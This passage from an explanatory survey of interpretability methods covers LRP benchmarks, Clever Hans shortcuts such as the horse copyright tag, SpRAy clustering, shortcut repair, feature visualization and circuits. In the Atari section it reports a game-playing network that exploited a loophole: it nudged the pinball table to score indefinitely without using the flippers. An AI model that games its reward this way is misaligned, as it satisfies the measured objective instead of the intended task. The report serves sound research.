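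Recent studies put LRP against stronger opponents than sensitivity analysis, and mixed rules have done well on image networks. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which introduces a rival method, measured how far scores fell as it removed pixels, and how often the strongest pixel lay on the object. These are its results for four older methods, with the settings that did best on pixel removal:

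| Method | Pixel removal (lower is better) | Strongest pixel on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 5.91 | 56% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 5.17 | 79% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 4.91 | 70% |
| LRP, mixed rules with gamma | 4.43 | 83% |

The mixture with the gamma rule was the best of the four methods on both measures. The epsilon rule was better than SmoothGrad at finding pixels that mattered to the score but worse at finding the object, which shows that these are different tasks.

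*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also favoured LRP. In its tests on the network ResNet-18, the steepest first drop came from removing the pixels ranked highest by LRP and by RISE, a method that covers random parts of the picture many times. These two methods also best balanced faithfulness, finding the object and stability under small changes to the photograph.

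LRP does less well on vision transformers, which cut a photograph into patches and use attention to decide how much each patch draws on the others. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed the 196 patches of a photograph one at a time, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and took the difference between the two resulting curves. On ImageNet, LRP scored 0.34, above attention rollout (0.27), which multiplies the attention values through the layers, but below two newer methods (0.37 and 0.38). The top-scoring method is the paper's own, so the order at the top deserves some caution, but LRP also scored below the other newer method.

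Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) made the widest of these comparisons in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, testing 13 methods on the same 1,000 photographs and eight image networks, mostly transformers of various designs. A method's rank on one network was a poor guide to its rank on another. The average correlation between rankings was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

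Nishankar and colleagues also showed that a test can easily make a method look better than it is. A common measure counts a heatmap as correct when its strongest pixel falls inside a box drawn around the object. Grad-CAM scored perfectly on three networks, but the boxes were so large that a random pixel landed inside 61 percent of the time. When the researchers used the exact outline of the object instead, only 51 to 60 percent of Grad-CAM's relevance on those networks lay within it. This stricter test covered only the gradient and Grad-CAM families, and no method exceeded 60 percent on any network.

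AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, could be compared on only one of the eight networks, because it has no rules for the kinds of attention in the others. On that network, it ranked fourth of 13 on the test with boxes. The comparison also ignored the sign of the relevance, which puts AttnLRP at a disadvantage because it separates evidence for an answer from evidence against it. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that classic LRP does not run on any of the modern networks tested in the paper. When the paper extended a transformer version of LRP to five newer designs without adding special rules, the relevance vanished completely in the deeper layers of four of them and more than tripled in the fifth.

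Both studies found that faithfulness correlation, a widely used measure, barely distinguishes between methods. It changes random groups of pixels and checks whether the groups with more relevance cause larger drops in the network's score. Nishankar and colleagues changed 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the picture, and caution that other settings might work better. *HiLRP* replaces the measure with conservation and agreement with Shapley values. Checking conservation can expose a broken calculation, such as one where relevance vanishes, but not a total that is divided wrongly among the pixels.

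Different measures of faithfulness do not always agree. *DocXEval* (2026), which tested explanations for systems that read documents, found moderate correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between one measure and several others, while two measures were unrelated to the rest. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces such conflicts to different ideas of what an explanation implies about the model and which comparisons could test it. For example, altering a watermark can test whether a network relied on it, but testing whether the rest of the picture played no part requires altering the rest of the picture.

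## What have heatmaps revealed about trained networks?

In the early twentieth century, a horse named Clever Hans was famous for doing arithmetic until people found that he was responding to his trainer's reactions. Researchers call it the Clever Hans effect when a model reaches the right answer by using a feature that only happens to accompany that answer in the data. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk is an example. Heatmaps have exposed similar faults in models that nobody can read directly, and the best-known case also involves horses.

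### The horse classifier

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two programs that recognise 20 kinds of object in Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. (Bach later published under the name Lapuschkin.) One program was a deep network, which was trained first on the much larger ImageNet and then adapted to Pascal VOC. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design without a deep network's many trained layers. It measures small patches of a grey copy of the photograph, summarises how they deviate from 256 typical patterns, and takes a weighted sum of the summary's entries, using learned weights. It summarises different areas of the picture separately, so it can learn, for instance, that a pattern matters only near the bottom.

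The researchers scored both programs by average precision, which is 100 percent when a program ranks every photograph that contains the object above every one that does not. Averaged over all 20 classes, the deep network scored much higher, 72.12 percent against 59.99. For horses the scores were nearly equal, 81.60 percent against 80.45, and did not show that the programs worked differently.

For a typical photograph, the heatmaps showed the deep network's relevance on the horse and rider, but almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance in the bottom left corner. That corner contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and those photographs came from the same horse-themed website. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

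When the researchers erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer found a horse, and the relevance in the corner disappeared. The deep network's answer and heatmap hardly changed. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), a later study by the same group, also describes the reverse test, in which pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow changed the classifier's answer to "horse".

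These two edits are better evidence than the heatmap that prompted them. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that explanations highlight whatever stands out in an image, whether or not it is useful for the task. Sharp lettering on grass certainly stands out, so a sceptic could have dismissed the highlighted corner on those grounds. That objection can't explain why an edit made the network classify a car as a horse.

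The tag cannot account for the whole score, since four fifths of the horse photographs had none. Many of the others showed riding competitions, and there the classifier relied on the hurdles. It had similar habits elsewhere. It recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and when Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a picture of a shipwreck on land, it answered "aeroplane". Bach and colleagues measured this reliance on surroundings with the ratio

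$$\mu=\frac{\text{average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's box}}{\text{average positive relevance per pixel inside the box}}.$$

For the Fisher vector classifier, boats and aeroplanes had especially high ratios. The deep network's ratios were generally lower.

The deep network in the horse example did not rely on the shortcut, although people often retell the story as a warning about deep networks. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, which is larger and more varied and includes several horse-like categories. The comparison therefore doesn't show that depth protects a model from shortcuts. A more systematic search found that the same deep network relied on a different shortcut.

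### Spectral relevance analysis

Nobody can look carefully at thousands of heatmaps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). A program sorts the heatmaps into clusters, and a person inspects only the clusters. The program computes an LRP heatmap for every photograph of one class, such as horses, shrinks each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 values, and links it to the few most similar ones. If the model has several distinct ways of recognising a horse, the linked heatmaps should form several clusters.

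To find out how many clusters there are, the program uses the graph Laplacian. If $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between heatmaps $i$ and $j$, $W$ is the table of all these strengths, and $D$ is a table with each heatmap's total link strength on its diagonal, then

$$L=D-W.$$

The eigenvalues of $L$ are the numbers $\lambda$ for which some vector $\mathbf{v}$ other than zero satisfies $L\mathbf{v}=\lambda\mathbf{v}$. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Take four heatmaps, with a link of strength 1 between the first two and another between the last two. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Now add a weak link of 0.1 between the second and third heatmaps. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and about 2.1. Only one is exactly zero, but the jump after the second value still points to two groups. This jump is called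 the eigengap. (The study used a normalised form of $L$, so that it could compare classes of different sizes.)

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four ways of recognising a horse:

- a horse with its rider
- a copyright tag in an upright photograph
- hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions
- a copyright tag in a wide photograph

The tag appears in two groups, probably because resizing the heatmaps to a common shape puts it in a different place for each format. SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the relevance lies, so a person has to work out that both groups show the same tag. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged ones, since the tag covers only a few pixels.

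The deep network had learned to treat a plain strip of blue along the edge of a photograph as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepts only square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels, which usually produced such a strip in photographs of aeroplanes. They missed this fault when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and later found it through a large eigengap. The network's output changed markedly when they padded the photographs in another way.

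Later work applied SpRAy to larger networks and image collections. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes how SpRAy revealed a watermark in the bottom left corner of pictures that VGG-16 labelled "garbage truck". *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the analysis to all of ImageNet and to collections of faces and skin lesions.

### Networks that play Atari games

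Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined networks that had learned to play Atari video games. Such a network receives the last four frames of the screen and outputs an estimate of the long-term reward for each possible move. The heatmap explains the highest of these estimates.

The network outscored human players at Video Pinball, but its heatmaps gave no relevance to the flippers, the levers that keep the ball in play. Recorded games showed that the network never used them. It steered the ball only by nudging the table, sending it through one switch four times to earn a bonus and then moving it to another switch where the network could keep scoring indefinitely. The nudges were gentle enough to avoid the game's penalty for tilting, though a real pinball machine would probably have ended the game after a few of them.

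Unlike in the copyright tag case, the network earned real points by exploiting a loophole in the game. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that a heatmap makes such a strategy obvious after one game, whereas an observer would have to watch many. That may be true, but counting the network's moves would also have shown that it never used the flippers.

Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, gave a more interesting result. The researchers trained six networks and saved each of them at 200 stages of training. They then showed every saved version the same recorded frames and measured the relevance of each object relative to its size:

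$$r=\frac{\text{relevance on the object}}{\text{relevance in the whole frame}}\times\frac{\text{area of the frame}}{\text{area of the object}}.$$

An object that covers 1 percent of the screen and receives 20 percent of the relevance has $r=20$. The ball gained relevance first, then the paddle a little later, and the edges of the wall after about 50 stages. Skilled players dig a tunnel at the edge so that the ball bounces around above the bricks, and the networks had begun to do this at about the same time as the edges gained relevance. Sensitivity analysis did not detect the tunnels at all.

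The heatmaps came from the alpha=1 rule, with a different rule for the pixels. They therefore probably depend very little on the upper layers, where a game-playing network would compute whether to move left or right. This makes the Breakout results better evidence of which objects the network had learned to detect than of how it selected its moves.

The network could have sensible heatmaps without understanding the game. Late in some games, it lost the ball while the paddle was at the right-hand edge. It then kept choosing "right" forever because nothing on the screen changed, and only a random move could start a new ball.

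### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many current models first learn from large collections of unlabelled data, and other developers then build on them. A shortcut learned during this initial training can pass into every system built on the model. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), a preprint later published in Nature Machine Intelligence, investigates such shortcuts. Its main examples are CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to their captions, and PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images.

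These models have no output score for "horse" or "pneumonia". They turn an image into a list of activations, and two images count as similar if their lists are similar. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains a similarity. If $\Phi_k(\mathbf{x})$ is the $k$-th activation for image $\mathbf{x}$, the similarity of two images and the share of it that belongs to part $i$ of one image together with part $i'$ of the other are

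$$y=\sum_k \Phi_k(\mathbf{x})\,\Phi_k(\mathbf{x}'),\qquad R_{ii'}=\sum_k R_i^{(k)}\,R_{i'}^{\prime(k)}.$$

Here $R_i^{(k)}$ is the ordinary LRP relevance of part $i$ for activation $k$, and the prime marks the second image. Suppose there is only one activation. For one X-ray it is 3, with 2 coming from a printed label and 1 from the lungs. For another X-ray it is 2, all from the label. The similarity is $3\times2=6$. Of this, $2\times2=4$ comes from the pair of labels, and $1\times2=2$ comes from the lungs of the first X-ray paired with the label of the second.

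The medical test imitated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of infected patients existed. The researchers combined 2,597 older X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 from a mixed collection on the website GitHub, 342 of which showed the disease. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6 percent overall, but only 75.2 percent on the GitHub images, where it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40 percent of the negative test cases (10 of only 25). BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP judged pairs of COVID-19 X-rays similar largely because both had text printed on them. The classifier could easily tell the two collections apart but struggled to tell sick from healthy patients within the GitHub collection.

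Other researchers have found signs of the same problem more directly. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of shortcuts in recordings of patients' speech, cites an experiment by Haynes and colleagues in which covering the lungs did not reduce the accuracy of certain COVID-19 models.

CLIP itself also relied on text. It rated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner of both. When Kauffmann and colleagues added the logo to every photograph in a test with eight kinds of truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent. When they then removed the channels in an early layer that responded most strongly to text, accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0 percent, and accuracy on the original photographs did not fall.

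SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same picture, used the truck itself. On photographs of fish they did worse, because they responded to the people holding the fish. When the test included only photographs with people, the accuracy of the classifier built on Barlow Twins fell from 83.1 to 75.6 percent, while an ordinary network trained with labels lost only two points. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts come less from the data than from the way the models learn. Cropping, for example, favours whatever is in the middle of the picture, which in these photographs was often a person.

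### Removing a shortcut

The simplest repair is to remove the shortcut from the training data and train again, but this requires someone to find every affected image. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* instead changes the network, with a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation. One of them looks for a direction $\mathbf{v}$, of length 1, in the activations of one layer that separates images with the shortcut from images without it. It then replaces the activations $\mathbf{a}$ of every image with

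$$\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top}(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{z}),$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the average for clean images. If $\mathbf{a}=(3,2)$, $\mathbf{z}=(1,0.5)$ and $\mathbf{v}=(0,1)$, the result is $(3,0.5)$. The second number no longer distinguishes images with the shortcut from those without, and the first is unchanged. A later variant leaves the activations alone and retrains the network with a penalty for responding to changes along $\mathbf{v}$.

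*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested five repair methods under hard conditions. Most of the tasks had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and in the symmetric versions the shortcut matched the right answer 98 percent of the time. Delzer and Bender measured accuracy separately for images with and without the shortcut in each class, then averaged the four results. The table shows these averages, in percent, for three of the methods on some of the tasks.

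| Task | Shortcut | Before repair | Projection | Penalty | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not (symmetric) | strength of a watermark | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond or not (symmetric) | gender | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer or not (symmetric) | colour of the slide | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer or not (asymmetric) | colour of the slide | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
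| Stage of an ovarian follicle | size of the follicle | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The counterfactual method changes each image just enough to reverse the network's answer, and a teacher then checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If the network now classifies a face as "smiling" only because the watermark is bolder, the altered image is added to the training data with the label "not smiling". This method had the best average accuracy on six of nine tasks. However, Bender helped to develop it, and the teacher in these tests was a second network trained on data without the shortcut. Someone using the method on a real problem would not have such a network.

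The projection and penalty methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels from SpRAy but could not obtain usable groups for four of the nine tasks. In the other five, mistakes in the grouping sometimes did harm. With SpRAy's labels, the penalty method left the follicle network at 68.8 percent, worse than before the repair.

Other recent studies report more success. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues found and reduced shortcuts in four medical collections, using both older image networks and vision transformers. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) uses explanations to remove a watermark from the training images before retraining. Its test used a mask of the watermark's location in place of human oversight, so it measured the removal of a known shortcut,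 not the discovery of an unknown one.

A network can also be trained to produce better heatmaps by penalising relevance outside the object. The heatmaps may then improve while the network still relies on its shortcut, an objection summed up in the title of *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026). Changing the image, as with the pasted tag, is a safer way to test the repair.

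### Scientific uses

Researchers also hope to learn about the world from what a network has found in its data. A convincing case would need a heatmap that pointed to something unknown and an independent experiment that then confirmed it. Well-documented examples are hard to find. BIFOLD's *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, a retrospective by the Berlin institute where much of this work took place, describes a network that recognises Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. An extension of LRP showed that the features the network used matched regions doctors already knew the disease affects. The match is a reason to trust the network, but it added no new knowledge about the disease.

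Explanations have a better record of correcting scientific claims. In drug research, networks predicted fairly accurately how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, and some researchers concluded that the networks had learned how the two interact. According to *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design*, explanations of the predictions and separate control calculations showed that the networks had largely memorised the molecules. Similar molecules often bind to related proteins with similar strength, so a network can predict binding strength well without having learned how they interact.

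### Shortcuts that heatmaps miss

The copyright tag was easy to spot because it was far from the horse. The Fisher vector classifier also recognised sheep by the texture of their wool and ignored their shape. Since the wool is on the sheep, the heatmaps put the relevance on the animal, and the ratio $\mu$ was low. By that measure the classifier appeared to rely on the right part of the image, but its average precision for sheep was only 49.58 percent, compared with 74.04 percent for the deep network.

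Colour causes the same difficulty. The tissue slides in Delzer and Bender's cancer task came from two hospitals, one with pinker slides and the other with more purple ones. The network learned to tell the hospitals apart. In the symmetric version of the task, it was 99 percent accurate on validation images with the same bias but 55.3 percent accurate on a balanced test, barely better than guessing. A heatmap would mark the tissue whether the network used colour or signs of cancer, because the same pixels carry both.

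Kauffmann and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in a program that looks for manufacturing defects by comparing a photograph, pixel by pixel, with pictures of flawless products. Its heatmaps mostly marked the real defects, with some relevance scattered over the background. Dividing the relevance between coarse and fine patterns revealed that much of the background relevance came from very fine detail unrelated to defects. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths away such detail, the share of defective products the program missed rose from 4 percent to 26 percent. Blurring every image slightly before the comparison restored most of its performance. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found shortcuts, at least in some cases, in every program of this type that it examined.

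SpRAy can sometimes find such shortcuts if it groups the relevance of neurons in a deeper layer, where colour and shape may occupy different channels even though they share pixels. Delzer and Bender tried this but got no usable groups for gender in either version of the hair-colour task, or for slide colour in the symmetric cancer task. Some of their successes took a long search through the settings, and they doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have repeated them.

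The viewer's knowledge matters with ordinary heatmaps too. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) trained networks on data with planted shortcuts, and included a study in which only some participants knew there might be a shortcut. It concludes that explanations can reveal a visible shortcut to people who know what to look for, but that the methods it tested could not reliably reveal an unknown one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some methods may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. The aeroplane photographs support both positions. The strip of blue was visible in the heatmaps, but experienced researchers overlooked it until a program grouped those heatmaps separately.

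## What do single neurons and connections respond to?

Relevance on a sheep's wool does not show whether a network detected the wool's texture or the animal's shape. To find out, researchers look for the inputs that make each neuron respond most strongly. They can search a collection of images for such inputs or compute one from scratch. In image networks, they usually treat a channel as one neuron, since all the neurons in it respond to the same pattern.

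### Finding an image and computing one

To search, a program runs a large collection of real photographs through the network, records the neuron's activation for each, and displays the photographs with the highest values, often the top nine. A researcher can also look further down the list to see what activates the neuron only moderately. But a photograph contains many things, so a neuron that responds to a bird on a branch may be detecting the bird or the branch, as Nguyen and colleagues point out in their 2019 survey. The collection may also lack the image that would activate the neuron most, and the top nine may show only one of several things the neuron detects.

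Activation maximisation computes the image instead. The program starts from random noise, keeps the network's weights fixed, and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the neuron's activation:

$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1}=\mathbf{x}_t+\eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a$ is the neuron's activation and $\eta$ is the step size. The derivative is the same kind of gradient that sensitivity analysis uses. *Feature Visualization* (2017) argues that computing an image this way separates what causes the response from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. The branch will appear in the computed image only if it raises the activation.

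The simplest case is a neuron with two inputs and weights (3, 4). Its activation, $3x_1+4x_2$, has no maximum unless the inputs are limited. Suppose the input must have length 1, meaning $x_1^2+x_2^2=1$. The input (1, 0) gives an activation of 3, and (0, 1) gives 4. The best input, (0.6, 0.8), gives $1.8+3.2=5$. This input is the weights divided by their length, 5. It gives the highest activation because the activation equals the length of the weights times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine is largest when the two point the same way.

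The update finds this input quickly. The activation's gradient is (3, 4) at every point. From (1, 0), a step of size 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.4), which the program shrinks back to length 1. The result is (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04. The next step reaches 4.56, and later steps approach 5.

A neuron in the first layer of an image network takes pixels as input, so its weights form a small picture, typically of an edge or a blob of colour. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that the images computed by activation maximisation are nearly the same as these weight patterns. The method is unnecessary for such a neuron, because a program can display the weights directly. A deeper neuron's weights connect it to other neurons rather than to pixels, so they do not form a picture.

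### Why deeper neurons yield noise

Without further constraints, searching for the input that most activates a deep neuron usually produces noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an example for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. The resulting image is a fine speckle with no recognisable pepper, but the network labels it "bell pepper".

Researchers only partly understand why the gradient changes fine detail more than coarse shapes. *Feature Visualization* attributes this partly to layers that shrink the image, because they leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) tentatively suggests another cause. In the first layer of its network, the five detectors for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest edges had an average of 5.4. A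 neuron in the next layer that uses both would need larger weights for the fine-edge detectors to have much effect on it. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would change fine detail more.

The neuron does respond strongly to the speckle, so the search has not failed. Clune, Nguyen and Yosinski said in the interview with NVIDIA that a colleague pointed a phone's image-recognition app at similar unrecognisable images on a screen, and the app was fooled too. They added that finding a recognisable image for a neuron doesn't solve this problem, because unrecognisable ones still excite it. A computed picture is therefore one of many inputs that excite the neuron, and the constraints select one that people can understand.

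### What the constraints add

Most constraints fit into the update as an extra step $r$, which makes the image a little more natural each time:

$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1}=r\!\left(\mathbf{x}_t+\eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}\right).$$

Yosinski and colleagues combined four such steps. They shrank all pixel values slightly, blurred the image, and set to zero both faint pixels and pixels that contributed little to the activation. They estimated each contribution as gradient times input, which matches LRP's basic rule. They tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the results and kept four. The pictures were much easier to recognise than earlier ones, but the researchers had chosen the settings on that basis.

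Each constraint can leave its own mark on the picture:

| Constraint | What the program does | What may not come from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | blurs the image or penalises differences between neighbouring pixels | soft outlines; real edges and fine textures may disappear with the noise |
| Jitter | shifts, turns or resizes the image at random before each step | an appearance of tolerance to such changes, since patterns that need exact alignment drop out |
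| Image generator | searches only among images that a second network can produce | realistic colours, whole objects and backgrounds |

The generator is the strongest of these constraints. Nguyen and colleagues describe one, trained on ImageNet photographs, that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image. The search changes those numbers instead of the pixels to maximise $a(G(\mathbf{h}))$, where $G(\mathbf{h})$ is the image generated from the list $\mathbf{h}$. The results look almost like photographs. But if the generator has learned that peppers have stalks, a stalk in the picture may come from the generator even if the neuron does not respond to stalks.

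They checked this with a network trained on photographs whose colour channels had been swapped. The generator had learned from normal photographs, yet the computed pictures had the swapped colours, so at least the colours came from the network under study. The test does not show the same for stalks, and the survey lists determining where a feature comes from as an open problem.

A researcher can check an idea drawn from a synthesized image by editing a real photograph. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees with no birds. They then removed the bird from a photograph of one on a branch, and the network's caption still included a bird.

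### The toolbox and the grocery store

Yosinski and colleagues also released the Deep Visualization Toolbox, which displays a network's activations live as it processes webcam video. It shows the 256 channels in the fifth layer of their network, each as a 13 by 13 grid of activations laid out like the image. When the user selects a channel, the program displays images computed to activate it strongly, the nine patches from training images that activate it most, and a map of which pixels in each patch mattered.

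One channel responded to both human and lion faces, even though ImageNet has no category for faces. The nine images that activated it most were all human. Another channel's top nine images showed only dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket. The computed images hinted at this response to flowers, which the top nine alone would not have revealed. Yosinski and colleagues were surprised to find such specific channels, since a network could equally well have spread each feature over many of them. They also noticed that when nothing in view belonged to a category the network was trained to recognize, the output scores fluctuated with the camera's noise, while channels like the face detector stayed fairly steady.

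A single computed picture can hide this variety, and starting from different random images usually gives nearly the same result, even for a neuron that has to recognise very different scenes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, dealt with this by choosing the starting images. For the "grocery store" output neuron, they recorded the activations that each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of grocery stores produced in a late layer. They then sorted the photographs into ten groups with similar activations, averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group, and started activation maximisation from each average.

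The results included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a storefront seen from the car park. All of them excited the same neuron, which Nguyen and colleagues call multifaceted. Some excited other output neurons even more, and the network labelled two of the pictures of produce "custard apple" and "fig" ahead of "grocery store". However, a search that starts from an average of storefronts begins with a blurred storefront, so part of the final picture was there before the network influenced it. The researchers also chose the number of groups themselves.

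*Feature Visualization* produced varied images for a neuron without starting from photographs, by computing several at once and penalising similarity between them. When only one image was computed for a particular neuron, it resembled the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron detected the texture of fur. Photographs in the collection that excited the neuron supported this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

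### Network dissection

A person has to name whatever a picture seems to show, which is slow and subjective. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming. They assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them pixel by pixel. For each channel, the program finds the level that its activations exceed at only 0.5 percent of positions, and marks the areas of each image above that level. It then compares those areas with the areas labelled for each concept, using a score called intersection over union:

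$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}}|M_k(\mathbf{x})\cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}}|M_k(\mathbf{x})\cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}.$$

Here $M_k(\mathbf{x})$ is the area of image $\mathbf{x}$ that channel $k$ marks, and $L_c(\mathbf{x})$ is the area labelled with concept $c$. The numerator is the number of pixels in both areas, and the denominator is the number in either. If a channel marks 100 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 60, and 20 pixels are in both, the score is $20/140$, or 0.14. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04.

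Raters judged labels for the channels of a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In the fifth layer, they agreed on a meaning for 194 of the 256 channels. For those channels, they accepted 71 percent of the program's labels, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 percent of the program's labels, because the collection had few concepts for simple patterns. Colours and textures dominated the lower layers, and objects dominated the upper ones, as the comparison with the visual cortex would suggest.

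*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the threshold of 0.04 is surprisingly low and that even the best published examples reach only about 0.30. If the channel's area and the labelled area are the same size, an overlap of about 8 percent of either area is enough to reach 0.04. Bau and colleagues had already said that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not which networks have more of them. This supports comparisons between networks more than it supports any individual label.

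A channel with a low overlap score can still be a useful detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a channel that scored only 0.09 for "airplane" in a network trained on scenes without object labels. On ImageNet photographs, which were not in the network's training data, that channel's activation alone separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent. The overlap is probably low because a coarse grid of activations cannot trace an aeroplane's outline.

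To test whether single channels deserve this attention, the 2017 study also applied a random rotation to a layer's activations. In a layer with 256 channels, a rotation replaces the 256 activations at each position with 256 mixtures of them. This loses no information, and a network that undid the rotation in its next layer would give exactly the same answers. After the rotation, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. It should have stayed about the same if the layer's concepts were spread evenly over all possible mixtures.

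David Bau told MIT News, in *Peering into neural networks*, that networks seemed to be approximating a "grandmother neuron", neuroscientists' name for a hypothetical cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that single channels are easier to interpret than random mixtures of them. A carefully chosen mixture might be easier still.

### Reading a connection

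We can interpret the weights between two neurons once we know what both neurons detect. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call a group of features and the weights that connect them a circuit. In a convolutional network, the connection between two channels is a small grid of weights, such as 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. A positive weight at the top of the grid means the earlier channel's pattern excites the later neuron when that pattern appears just above the centre.

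Their car detector is in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet. It responds when there are windows at the top of its part of the image and wheels at the bottom. A simplified version, with invented weights, needs only two positions:

| Connection from | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Window detector | +1 | −1 |
| Wheel detector | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the car is upright, so that the window detector has an activation of 2 at the top and the wheel detector has an activation of 2 at the bottom. The car detector's sum is $2+2=4$. If the car is upside down, the sum is $-2-2=-4$, which ReLU turns into zero. The weights thus describe what a car looks like to this network for every photograph, whereas an LRP heatmap applies to only one.

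This interpretation depends on the labels "window" and "wheel" being right, and Olah and colleagues examined simpler features most carefully. They give seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Images computed to excite these neurons show curves, as do the photographs that excite them most. When the researchers slowly rotated such a photograph, one neuron's response faded as that of the neuron for the next angle grew. The weights leading into a curve detector are also arranged in a curve, with positive weights from detectors for shorter curves at each point along it. Finally, the researchers set all the weights by hand according to this description, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

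Few claims about neural networks have been tested so thoroughly. Someone who understands a circuit should also be able to predict what happens when its weights change, so experiments can show that a description of the circuit is wrong. Olah and colleagues still do not know what the many smaller weights leading into the curve detectors do. They found curve detectors in several other networks, but they call their evidence that different networks learn the same circuits anecdotal.

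### Neurons with several meanings

In the next layer, the car detector connects to a number of neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues had expected to find another neuron that detected only cars. A different neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its computed images show whiskers and shiny metal separately, not some property that the two share. Neurons like these, which respond to things with no obvious connection, are called polysemantic. The grocery-store neuron differs from them because storefronts and rows of produce belong to one idea.

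Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

Olah and colleagues suggest that such neurons result from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A small example shows how this can work. Take four neurons, A, B, C and D, and let each feature activate two of them:

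| Feature | Neurons it activates |
|---|---|
| cat | A and B |
| car | A and C |
| tree | A and D |
| boat | B and C |
| lamp | B and D |
| dog | C and D |

Four neurons now represent six features, and each neuron responds to three unrelated things. The next layer can still detect a cat by computing

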